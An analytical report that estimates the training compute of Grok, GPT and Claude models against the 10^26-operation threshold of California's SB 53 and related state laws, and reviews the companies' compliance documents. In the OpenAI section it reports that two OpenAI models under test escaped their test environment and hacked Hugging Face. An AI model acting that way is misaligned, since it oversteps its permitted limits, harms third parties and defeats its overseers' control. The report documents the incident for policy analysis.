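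The Grok 4 estimate depends on the Grok 3 estimate. Epoch AI arrived at 246 million H100-hours for Grok 4 by starting from what it knew of Grok 3's training and assuming how much xAI had scaled it up, so an error in the Grok 3 estimate would carry over. The totals of 4.6 and 5 × 10^26 operations are also too rough for the difference between them to show how much computing the extra reinforcement learning took.

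The chip-hour and operation figures for Grok 4 do not match perfectly. At 35 per cent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 246 million H100-hours come to 3.1 × 10^26 operations. Reaching 5 × 10^26 would take about 56 per cent utilisation, which is above the institute's typical range of 30 to 50 per cent. In 8-bit arithmetic, 28 per cent would be enough. The lower total is perhaps safer to rely on, and it still puts Grok 4 at three times the threshold.

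Epoch AI also estimated that the run used about 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity over 246 million H100-hours. It started with the 700 watts that an H100 in Colossus draws at most, then multiplied by 2.03 to account for switches and other equipment, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by 0.75 because chips rarely draw their full power. Gas turbines supplied most of the electricity, so Epoch AI estimates that the run emitted about 154,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. It also estimates that cooling and gas generation used about 750 million litres of water.

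The institute estimated the cost at $490 million both by pricing the chip-hours at rental rates of $1.90 to $2.20 each and by adding the chips' loss in value during the run to the cost of the electricity. At about $2 per chip-hour, a run that just reached 10^26 operations at 35 per cent utilisation would cost roughly $160 million.

Stanford University has published a much lower estimate of the emissions, 72,816 tonnes, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Stanford Number That Reframes the AI Debate*. The gap may come from different assumptions about the power supply. If it came entirely from a smaller training run, Grok 4's training would still have used about 2.4 × 10^26 operations.

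Grok 4 was still the largest training run known to Epoch AI in 2026, but the extra compute improved the model less than one might expect. Transformer reports that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, and quotes Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology as saying that xAI "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result". An estimate of Grok 4's compute based only on its quality would probably have been too low.

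### The 2026 models

xAI has released several models since Grok 4, and the evidence on them is thinner.

The smallest model, Grok 4.20, is probably under the threshold, though reinforcement learning could push its total over. It was the current model in April 2026 and had 500 billion parameters, according to alby13 (2026), a personal blog. IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026) gives the same size for the model that was running Grok on the social network X that June. Even if all its parameters were active, pre-training a model of that size would take about 33 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. xAI says only that its data sets contain "trillions to tens of trillions of tokens".

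Grok 4.5, released on 8 July 2026, is larger. Musk said that xAI built it on a new base model with 1.5 trillion parameters. According to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026), the company trained the model on "tens of thousands" of Nvidia GB300 chips, each roughly two and a half times as fast as an H100. If it used 50,000 of them for 60 days at 35 per cent utilisation, the total would be about 2.3 × 10^26 operations. At the same utilisation, the total would be 4.5 × 10^25 with 20,000 chips for 30 days and about 8 × 10^26 with 90,000 chips for 120 days.

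Grok 4.5 is probably above the threshold, though its parameter count also leaves room for doubt. The model would cross the threshold at about 11 trillion training tokens if all 1.5 trillion parameters were active, or about 89 trillion if only an eighth were. xAI also ran reinforcement learning across tens of thousands of chips, which raises the total compute in either case.

Grok 4.6 came out on 12 August 2026. xAI's engineers trained it for longer than its predecessor, then added fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). If they continued from Grok 4.5, all of that model's training compute counts towards Grok 4.6's total. If they started afresh, the longer run still makes a higher total than Grok 4.5's likely. Grok 4.8 had finished pre-training and entered reinforcement learning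 by 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026), but its chip and parameter counts are not public.

xAI has not released Grok 5, which Musk said in November 2025 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as the base of Grok 3 and Grok 4. In April 2026 he said that Colossus 2, xAI's newer Memphis data centre, was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* ("How strong can Grok 5 be?", 2026) notes that Musk has not said which of these models will become Grok 5, and that xAI has published neither its final number of active parameters nor its training compute.

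Musk also said that pre-training the 10-trillion-parameter model takes about two months, alby13 reports. At 35 per cent utilisation, a two-month run would stay under 10^26 operations only if xAI used fewer than about 54,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than 5 per cent of the 1.1 million that Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates for the whole site in August. Anthropic and the coding company Cursor also use the site's chips, and the seven models had to share the rest. Still, xAI seems unlikely to give its largest model so small a share.

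| Model | Status | Training compute | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | Released August 2024 | About 3 × 10^25 | Probably below |
| Grok 3 | Released February 2025 | 3 to 4.6 × 10^26 | Above |
| Grok 4 | Released July 2025 | 3 to 5 × 10^26 | Above |
| Grok 4 Fast, Grok Code Fast 1, Grok 4.1 | Training began by May 2025 | No estimate; over if built on Grok 3's base | Undetermined |
| Grok 4.20 | In use by April 2026 | Under 10^26 in pre-training, unless it used over 33 trillion tokens | Probably below |
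| Grok 4.5 | Released July 2026 | About 2 × 10^26, but possibly 5 × 10^25 | Probably above |
| Grok 4.6 | Released August 2026 | Likely more than Grok 4.5 | Probably above |
| Grok 4.8 | In testing, December 2026 | No estimate | Undetermined |
| Grok 5 | In training, December 2026 | No estimate; very likely over 10^26 | Probably above |

### Revenue and affiliates

xAI also clearly meets the $500 million revenue test. xAI bought X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, according to Sacra. SpaceX's share-sale filing reports xAI and X together as an "AI" segment. That segment had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025, according to the investor Tunguz, more than six times the bar.

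SpaceX's revenue now counts as well, because SpaceX controls xAI. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reported consolidated 2025 revenue of $18.67 billion, which already includes the AI segment. The two companies may have been affiliates even before the purchase, through Musk, who holds a majority of SpaceX's voting power according to its *S-1/A*. This makes no practical difference, since X's revenue would have been enough.

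xAI will clearly also meet the revenue test in 2027, when the test uses 2026 revenue, because the AI segment alone took in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026. xAI is therefore a large frontier developer under all three definitions.

### What xAI has published under SB 53

xAI published a *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* on 31 December 2025, the day before SB 53 took effect. In it, the company states that the framework "complies with" the California law and copies out the law's definition of catastrophic risk. An earlier framework from August 2025, in which xAI (2025) used a higher bar of more than one hundred deaths, predates the law.

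In its December framework, xAI does not call itself a frontier developer or a large frontier developer, and it gives no training compute for any model. But only large frontier developers have to publish such a framework, so by saying that its framework complies with the law, xAI comes close to accepting that it is one. This is stronger evidence of its status than a voluntary safety policy that does not mention the law would be.

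xAI (2026) has since issued a new version, effective 30 June 2026, that does not name the California law at all. It cites the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI instead, and promises to report incidents to the authorities when "applicable laws and regulations" require it. The change probably says more about which regulator the company had in mind than about its status in California, which depends on its training runs and revenue.

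Its record on transparency reports for individual models is less consistent. Park (2026) noted at the time, in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, that xAI had released Grok 4.5 without a model card. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July, six days after the launch. If Grok 4.5 is a frontier model, its report was due by the launch, so xAI missed the deadline unless it had published the required information elsewhere. xAI may have thought the model was under the threshold, but the delay could just as easily be an oversight. The card's training section lists data sources and stages, but not the number of operations.

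## OpenAI: GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the 2026 models

OpenAI almost certainly falls under all three laws, but the status of many of its models is unclear because it has not published the training compute of any flagship model since GPT-4. It has also disclosed less about its chips than xAI has. A newer model did not necessarily take more training compute than the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier.

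### The models before GPT-4.5

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of the 10^26 threshold. Transformer reports that leaked data analysed by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, suggest OpenAI trained it on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. The A100, an older Nvidia chip, is about a third as fast as an H100, so at 35 per cent utilisation the run would have taken between 2.3 and 2.5 × 10^25 operations.

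GPT-4o, from May 2024, is probably under the threshold too. Its training compute, estimated from its test scores, is 3.8 × 10^25 operations. In a separate study of OpenAI's spending in 2024, Epoch AI used a range of 1 to 5 × 10^25. Epoch presumes that OpenAI made its first reasoning models, such as o1, by training GPT-4o further, and assumed that this added between 1 and 30 per cent of the original model's compute. Even at the top of both ranges, the total is 6.5 × 10^25, which is below the threshold.

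The estimated range for Sora Turbo, a video generator from the same period, is much wider, from 10^24 to 10^26 operations. Where it falls in that range may not matter, because a system that only makes videos may not be general enough to count as a foundation model.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It is not a reasoning model, so outsiders could estimate its compute from test scores. Epoch AI used this method for its mid-2025 list and estimated 6.4 × 10^25 operations, which is under the threshold. Given the method's usual errors, there is roughly a 29 per cent chance that the true figure is over 10^26.

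OpenAI's own remarks suggest a higher figure. At the launch it said that "with every new order of magnitude of compute comes novel capabilities". *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, an article on the launch, took this to mean that the model used possibly ten times as much computing as its predecessor. Ten times GPT-4's total would be 2.1 × 10^26 operations, and ten times GPT-4o's would be 3.8 × 10^26. The remark is too vague to prove much, but GPT-4.5 needed only 4.8 times as much computing as GPT-4 to cross the threshold.

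The best evidence on GPT-4.5 is about the chips used to train it. In its spending study, Epoch AI estimated the model's cost from the size of the cluster and the length of the run, because it knew more about those than about the number of operations. It identified the cluster as a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and used satellite images and an outside estimate to put its size at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. It estimated that the run lasted 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. Both ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

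The study estimates the cost but not the total number of operations, which can be calculated from the same inputs. The middle row uses the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale, and all rows assume 16-bit arithmetic.

| Chips and length of run | At 30% utilisation | At 35% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 H100s for 90 days | 9.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 63,000 H100s for 122 days | 2.0 × 10^26 | 2.3 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^26 |
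| 100,000 H100s for 165 days | 4.3 × 10^26 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 7.1 × 10^26 |

Even with the smallest cluster and the shortest run, GPT-4.5 would fall under the threshold only if utilisation was below about 32 per cent. If the errors in the estimates of chips, days and utilisation are independent and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the chance of a total under 10^26 is about 4 per cent. If all three tend to be wrong in the same direction, it is about 14 per cent.

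The midpoint of the chip-based estimate is 3.6 times the estimate from test scores. Test-score estimates have been off by nearly a factor of five before, so the two estimates are consistent. Giving more weight to the more precise one gives a combined estimate of about 1.7 × 10^26 operations, with roughly a 90 per cent chance that the true figure is over the threshold.

There is also good reason to think that the test scores gave too low a figure for GPT-4.5's training compute. The method assumes that a model scores about as well as others trained with the same amount of computing, but GPT-4.5 seems to have done worse. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI found it weaker at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

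The 6.4 × 10^25 figure is still on the 2025 list, but later statements from the institute imply a higher one. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of pre-training GPT-4.5 at around $200 million, while a footnote gives an expected cost slightly below Grok 4's $500 million. At $2 per H100-hour and 35 per cent utilisation, $200 million buys 1.3 × 10^26 operations and $500 million buys 3.2 × 10^26. GPT-4.5 is therefore probably above the threshold.

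### GPT-5

Epoch AI's best guess for GPT-5's training compute is about 5 × 10^25 operations, and it considers a total under 10^26 likely. It based this estimate on the model's active parameters, the number of training tokens and the amount of reinforcement learning. It was least certain about reinforcement learning, which it estimated at anywhere from 10 to 200 per cent of the pre-training compute.

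An example shows how much each input matters. Suppose that GPT-5 has 100 billion active parameters, which would make it a medium-sized model by 2025 standards. The formula based on parameters and data then gives these totals:

| Training tokens | Pre-training alone | With 10% more for reinforcement learning | With 50% more | With 200% more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 5.4 × 10^25 |
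| 60 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 | 5.4 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| 100 trillion | 6.0 × 10^25 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 9.0 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^26 |

With 100 billion active parameters, GPT-5 would cross the threshold only with a great deal of reinforcement learning. If it had 200 billion, every compute total would double, and pre-training on 60 trillion tokens plus 50 per cent more compute for reinforcement learning would be enough.

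Heavy reinforcement learning is plausible for GPT-5. Until reasoning models arrived in September 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much computing for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI cites one estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would have matched pre-training compute by May 2025, three months before OpenAI released GPT-5. Developers may not have kept up that pace, since they also have to build the tasks that the models practise on.

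### Why a better model took less computing

GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, such as coding and search, even though it probably took less computing to train. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. With new reasoning methods, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and it cost far less because post-training started from such a low base. Epoch estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold and get the same performance, so $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could match a model like GPT-4.5, which had $200 million of pre-training. Epoch calls the tenfold figure rough because the data are limited and the figure varies from test to test.

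That explains why OpenAI could use less computing, but it could also have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 and got a still better model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI was short of time. Reinforcement learning on a large model is slow and expensive because the model has to write out many attempts at each task. OpenAI would have needed many experiments to get it right, and more high-quality training tasks than it had. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to run for users, though Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered.

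OpenAI was also short of chips. Josh You estimated that it had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, according to Transformer. Each earlier GPT model had taken about 100 times as much computing as the one before, so a GPT-5 on the same trend would have needed more than 10^27 operations. You thought this would occupy around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which he said "would be pretty irresponsible" when the company also needed them for experiments and for serving users. This explains why OpenAI did not go to 10^27, but a run of 10^26 operations would have needed only a tenth as much computing, so the shortage does not by itself show that GPT-5 stayed under the threshold.

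The comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 covers only the final training runs. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more computing than developing GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. This matters if regulators count trial runs towards a model's total, which the laws leave unclear. Taking GPT-5 from 5 × 10^25 to 10^26 operations would cost about $80 million at $2 per H100-hour, less than 1 per cent of that $9 billion.

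GPT-5 is probably below the threshold on the narrower count. Whether it exceeds the threshold has few legal consequences, because OpenAI released the model almost five months before California's SB 53 took effect and so owed no transparency report for it at launch.

### GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4

OpenAI released its next few models both before and after 1 January 2026, and there is no public estimate of their training compute. SemiAnalysis believes that OpenAI did not complete another pre-training run between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5, according to bayesiansapien (2026), a personal blog summarising the firm's analysis. If so, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 reuse an older base model and differ mainly in their post-training.

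The compute that counts toward the legal threshold may still have grown with each model. If OpenAI made each model by training the previous one further, every round of post-training counts toward the latest model's total. If pre-training took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the estimate for GPT-4o, the series would cross the threshold once its combined post-training exceeded 6.2 × 10^25, about 1.6 times the pre-training. If OpenAI instead went back to the base model each time, each model's total includes only its own round of post-training. OpenAI has not said which it did, so it is unclear whether these models exceed the threshold.

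### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.5, code-named "Spud", on 23 April 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model*, 2026). According to bayesiansapien, OpenAI pre-trained it on Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and ran its reinforcement learning on a cluster of newer GB200s. OpenAI charges twice as much for it as for GPT-5.4, which suggests a larger model, though companies set prices for many reasons.

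GPT-5.5 is probably above the threshold, but this conclusion relies on second-hand reports about its training. No one has published the length of its pre-training run or the number of chips used. At 35 per cent utilisation, a run would pass 10^26 operations in 82 days on 40,000 H100s and in 33 days on 100,000. OpenAI had access to a cluster in that range for GPT-4.5 in 2024. It had far more chips when it started GPT-5.5, its first new base model in over a year, so it would have had little reason to use less compute than it did for GPT-4.5. Reinforcement learning adds to the total.

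GPT-5.6 followed in July 2026 as a family of three: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper model; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the kinds of data and the use of reinforcement learning, but gives no figures for chips, parameters or operations. OpenAI does report using more than 700,000 A100-equivalent hours for one safety test, an automated search for prompts that get around the models' safeguards. That is about 0.3 per cent of the chip time that a run of 10^26 operations would take.

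Sol is probably above the threshold. If OpenAI built it on GPT-5.5, its total includes that model's training compute. If OpenAI trained a new base model for its flagship, that run was probably at least as large. Terra and Luna are smaller, and OpenAI may have trained them separately. In that case, their totals could be far lower, as they were for OpenAI's earlier small models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o mini took 10^24 to 10^25 operations to train, compared with 1 to 5 × 10^25 for GPT-4o. It is unclear whether Terra or Luna exceeds the threshold.

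### GPT-6 Astra

The evidence is much better for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI said it trained the model on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. Even if those chips were no faster than H100s, they would pass the threshold in only 33 days. Chips of the GB200 generation, which are about two and a half times as fast, would take 13 days.

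OpenAI has not said how long the training took. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which the European Union requires, states that OpenAI's web crawler collected data for the model until about May 2026 and that the last data of any kind dates from 6 August. If pre-training started only after the crawl ended, OpenAI had about three months for all training. Sixty of those days on 100,000 chips would produce 1.8 × 10^26 operations at H100 speed and 4.5 × 10^26 at GB200 speed. An earlier start would allow more.

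OpenAI also states in the summary that GPT-6 Astra "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". Its total must therefore come from its own training, not from that of GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 generated some of the text in its training data, but the model would be over the threshold without counting the computing used to generate that text.

The summary gives the amount of text only as "more than 10 trillion tokens", the highest of the three brackets on the form. That is too vague to determine whether the model reached 10^26 operations using the formula based on parameters and data. With 10 trillion tokens, the model would need about 1.7 trillion active parameters to reach that level, and with 50 trillion tokens, about 330 billion.

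A large training run would also fit OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, which credits large investments in pre-training and reinforcement learning, and the model's price of $10 per million input tokens, twice that of GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had predicted a year earlier that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, since developers could not keep relying on post-training gains that took little compute. GPT-6 Astra would be under the threshold only if OpenAI used its 100,000 chips for a few weeks at most, which is very unlikely for a new flagship. The model therefore counts as above the threshold.

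GPT-6.2 Astra was available by mid-November, when Epoch AI tested it on its own staff's work (*Our latest work*). OpenAI wrote that its account of GPT-6 Astra's training data also applies to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", which suggests that OpenAI makes later versions by training the same model further. If GPT-6.2 Astra was made this way, its total training compute is higher than GPT-6 Astra's.

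| Model | Released | Training compute | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 2 × 10^25 | Probably below |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 2024 | 1 to 6.5 × 10^25 | Probably below |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 from test scores; 1.1 to 5 × 10^26 from chips | Probably above |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Over 10^25; no closer estimate | Undetermined |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 5 × 10^25 | Probably below |
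| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 | Late 2025 to early 2026 | No estimate; depends on how post-training adds up | Undetermined |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | No estimate; over if the run was as large as GPT-4.5's | Probably above |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | No estimate; likely at least as much as GPT-5.5 | Probably above |
| GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna | July 2026 | No estimate | Undetermined |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About 2 to 5 × 10^26 for a 60-day run | Above |
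| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | No estimate; over if built on GPT-6 Astra | Probably above |

### Whether the laws cover OpenAI

OpenAI is a frontier developer if any one of these models crossed the threshold, whether or not GPT-5 did. Because of GPT-6 Astra, it qualifies under the New York and Illinois laws, and has qualified under California's since at least the start of that model's training.

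For the first months of 2026, OpenAI's status in California depends on its earlier models. GPT-4.5 alone makes it roughly 90 per cent likely that OpenAI qualifies as a frontier developer. The model counts even though OpenAI trained it before the law existed. OpenAI had probably also begun pre-training GPT-5.5 by early 2026, which would be enough if it already intended that model to pass the threshold.

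OpenAI meets the revenue test for a large frontier developer. According to Epoch AI, its revenue was about $3.7 billion in 2024, more than seven times the $500 million threshold. Its revenue has grown since.

### OpenAI's SB 53 documents

OpenAI has come closer than xAI to saying outright that the California law, SB 53, applies to it. On 28 May 2026, it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to show how its practices fit with new legal requirements. OpenAI calls the document "our Frontier AI Framework" under the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, the official name of SB 53. Only large frontier developers have to publish such a framework. OpenAI also says the document explains how it fulfils its "regulatory obligations", and it names a subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo LLC, as responsible for complying with the act "for covered models in the United States". That wording would make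 little sense if OpenAI had no covered models.

OpenAI's framework does not list the models it covers. OpenAI says it applies to "frontier models as defined under the TFAIA" and to general-purpose models with systemic risk under the European Union's AI Act, which presumes such risk at 10^25 operations. The framework could therefore cover a model such as GPT-5, estimated at 5 × 10^25 operations, because of European law alone. This means outsiders cannot conclude that a model exceeds the American threshold just because OpenAI has applied the framework to it.

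The same difficulty affects the reports on individual models. OpenAI says it records its risk assessments for covered models in a "Safety and Security Model Report", which it says is the same as a transparency report under the California act. It also publishes system cards when it launches models, and did so long before any law required them.

OpenAI's older safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, classifies models by what they can do and, OpenAI notes, does not depend on legal compute thresholds as the new framework does. This difference mattered in a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February 2026. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused the company of breaking SB 53 by not following its own safety policy (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity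 risk, and the group argued that the Preparedness Framework then required extra safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a high-risk model could also work independently for long periods, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It admitted that its policy's wording was "ambiguous" and said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". Nolan does not report OpenAI arguing that the law did not apply.

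Most of SB 53's framework duties concern frontier models, so if GPT-5.3-Codex took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, OpenAI could have argued that the law did not require its framework to cover that model. OpenAI did not make this argument, which is weak evidence that the model was over the threshold. It may have preferred not to reveal anything about its training compute, or it may have thought that it had to follow its published policy for every model the policy covered, whatever the model's size. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

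The threshold has mattered more to OpenAI's legal position since the May framework. The company's SB 53 document now covers only models that meet a legal definition, so a future dispute of this kind could depend on how many operations were used to train a model.

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). The month before, two models it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Politico reported that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. The extension would not change which firms the law covers, but it would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents before release. They would then have to decide during training, not only at launch, whether a model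 will pass 10^26 operations.

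## Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 and the 2026 models

Anthropic has accepted since December 2025 that California's SB 53 applies to it. For almost a year after that, it did not publicly say how much computing its newest models took. On 4 December 2026, it disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 operations. The laws very probably still cover Anthropic, but only because of a few of its largest models.

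### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's largest model of early 2024, took 1.6 × 10^25 operations to train, about a sixth of the threshold. The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June, is 3.6 × 10^25 and comes from test scores. Given that method's usual errors, there is about an 11 per cent chance that the true figure is over 10^26.

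The training cost makes that chance even smaller. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the model cost "a few $10M's to train". At $2 per H100-hour and 35 per cent utilisation, $30 million buys 1.9 × 10^25 operations and $50 million buys 3.1 × 10^25, while a run of 10^26 would cost about $160 million. Amodei also said Anthropic had not used a larger or more expensive model in the training, so the legal question about distillation does not apply.

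Epoch AI used a similar remark about cost to estimate 3.4 × 10^25 operations for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with a range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26. The top of that range reaches the threshold, but Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that the model "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model", in a note that Willison (2025) reproduces.

Newer data from Anthropic suggest that the two models share much of their training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pre-training losses, a measure of how well a model predicts text at the end of pre-training. Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability tests. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic pre-trained one base model and improved it through reinforcement learning. In that case, the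 total for 3.7 Sonnet includes the base that 3.5 Sonnet used, and Anthropic's remark to Mollick implies that the pre-training of all three was under the threshold. This report counts all three as probably below it.

### Claude Opus 4

Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it took 1.5 × 10^26 operations, but the evidence is much weaker than for Grok 3. Epoch AI had no chip count, parameter count or usable test scores for Opus 4, so it reasoned from Anthropic's smaller models. It thought that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 1 to 4 × 10^25 operations, and guessed that Claude Sonnet 4, which might be a scaled-up version of 3.5 Sonnet, took 5 × 10^25. Opus 4 was larger than either, so Anthropic almost certainly used more computing for it than for 3.5 Sonnet, and perhaps as much as OpenAI used for GPT-4.5 or xAI for Grok 3.

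That reasoning gave a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, whose midpoint on a logarithmic scale is exactly 10^26. Epoch AI published a figure nearer the top, 1.5 × 10^26, and does not explain why.

Some evidence supports the higher figure. Less than three months before it released Opus 4, Anthropic told Mollick that its future models would be much bigger than 3.7 Sonnet. Three times the estimate for 3.7 Sonnet would be just over the threshold. Anthropic also had enough chips, since a quarter of its estimated fleet at the end of 2024 could have done 10^26 operations in about 63 days.

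The December 2026 disclosure is some evidence that Opus 4 is under the threshold, although it does not cover that model, which dates from 2025. Anthropic said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, and several later and stronger Opus models appear to be under the threshold. Epoch AI's figure alone would put Opus 4 probably above the threshold, but with the newer evidence its status is undetermined.

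The answer has little legal effect, because Anthropic released Opus 4 seven months before SB 53 came into force.

### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Two of Anthropic's co-founders made the disclosure. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, published the pre-training loss data in reply to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki had proposed in November that developers use pre-training measurements to agree on limits to AI development. Kaplan argued that neither pre-training loss nor training compute is a good guide to what a model can do.

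Sam McCandlish, who works on scaling and safety, said that some of the models under 10^26 operations had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) points out that the totals include post-training and that Anthropic wrote that in many cases its models "used considerably less" than 10^26.

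"Most" suggests that at least one 2026 model exceeded the threshold, since Anthropic could otherwise have said that all of them were under it. McCandlish also said that a lower threshold might bring more Claude models under regulation, which implies that the current one already covers some. Neither he nor Kaplan is reported to have named them.

Anthropic's count may also differ from the legal one. Neither IT之家 nor Radar Digital reports whether Anthropic's totals include the training of earlier models that a new model builds on, which the legal total includes, or the computing used to produce synthetic data. Anthropic uses synthetic data, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. Any omitted computing could push a model at 9 × 10^25 operations over the threshold, but is unlikely to do so for one at 3 × 10^25.

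Anthropic had a reason to stress low figures, since they supported Kaplan's argument and made the company look efficient. But since June 2026 it has also proposed lowering the state laws' threshold to 10^25 operations for large developers, which would cover every Claude model on Epoch AI's 2025 list, back to Claude 3 Opus. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes its training is more efficient than theirs. He also said that publishing the information would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage. On balance, the disclosure is the best evidence available about the 2026 Claude models.

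McCandlish's statement is poor evidence about other developers' models. He said the Hugging Face incident fell outside the law because of the 10^26 threshold, which would imply that the OpenAI models responsible were below it. But he also said that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data. OpenAI's request to California suggests a different reason, that the law does not cover models still in testing.

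### Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5

At least one outside analyst lowered his estimates after the disclosure. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 series with 3 × 10^26 operations. He then replied to backslashN that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably under 10^26 and that Opus 5 might be too.

Nesov's method starts from the price of the models. From what Anthropic charges, its likely profit margin and how efficiently chips run a model, he infers the number of active parameters. He then assumes that Anthropic chose the amount of training data that gives the best model for a given amount of computing, which is a fixed number of tokens per active parameter. The formula based on parameters and data does the rest:

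| | Active parameters | Tokens per active parameter | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the disclosure | 650 billion | 120 | 3.0 × 10^26 |
| After the disclosure | 450 billion | 60 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

Nesov got the lower figures by assuming that chips serve the model less efficiently than he had thought, so the same price implies a smaller model. He also now thinks Anthropic trained in 16-bit arithmetic instead of 8-bit, on the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s instead of 50,000. At 40 per cent utilisation for three months, that many H100s would do 7.8 × 10^25 operations, close to the revised total.

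Nesov chose the new assumptions to fit what Anthropic had said, so the agreement between the two calculations is not independent support. The revision is more useful as a measure of how wrong such estimates can be, since a careful analyst using reasonable assumptions was apparently too high by a factor of about four. The new estimate is also close to the threshold. At 60 tokens per active parameter, a model passes 10^26 operations at about 530 billion active parameters, only 17 per cent more than Nesov's 450 billion.

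Nesov also thinks Anthropic continues pre-training the same base model between releases. If so, the legal total grows with each release, as it may have done from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. He suggests Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from Mythos 5, a much larger model, though Mythos 5's computing probably would not count towards Opus 4.8's total.

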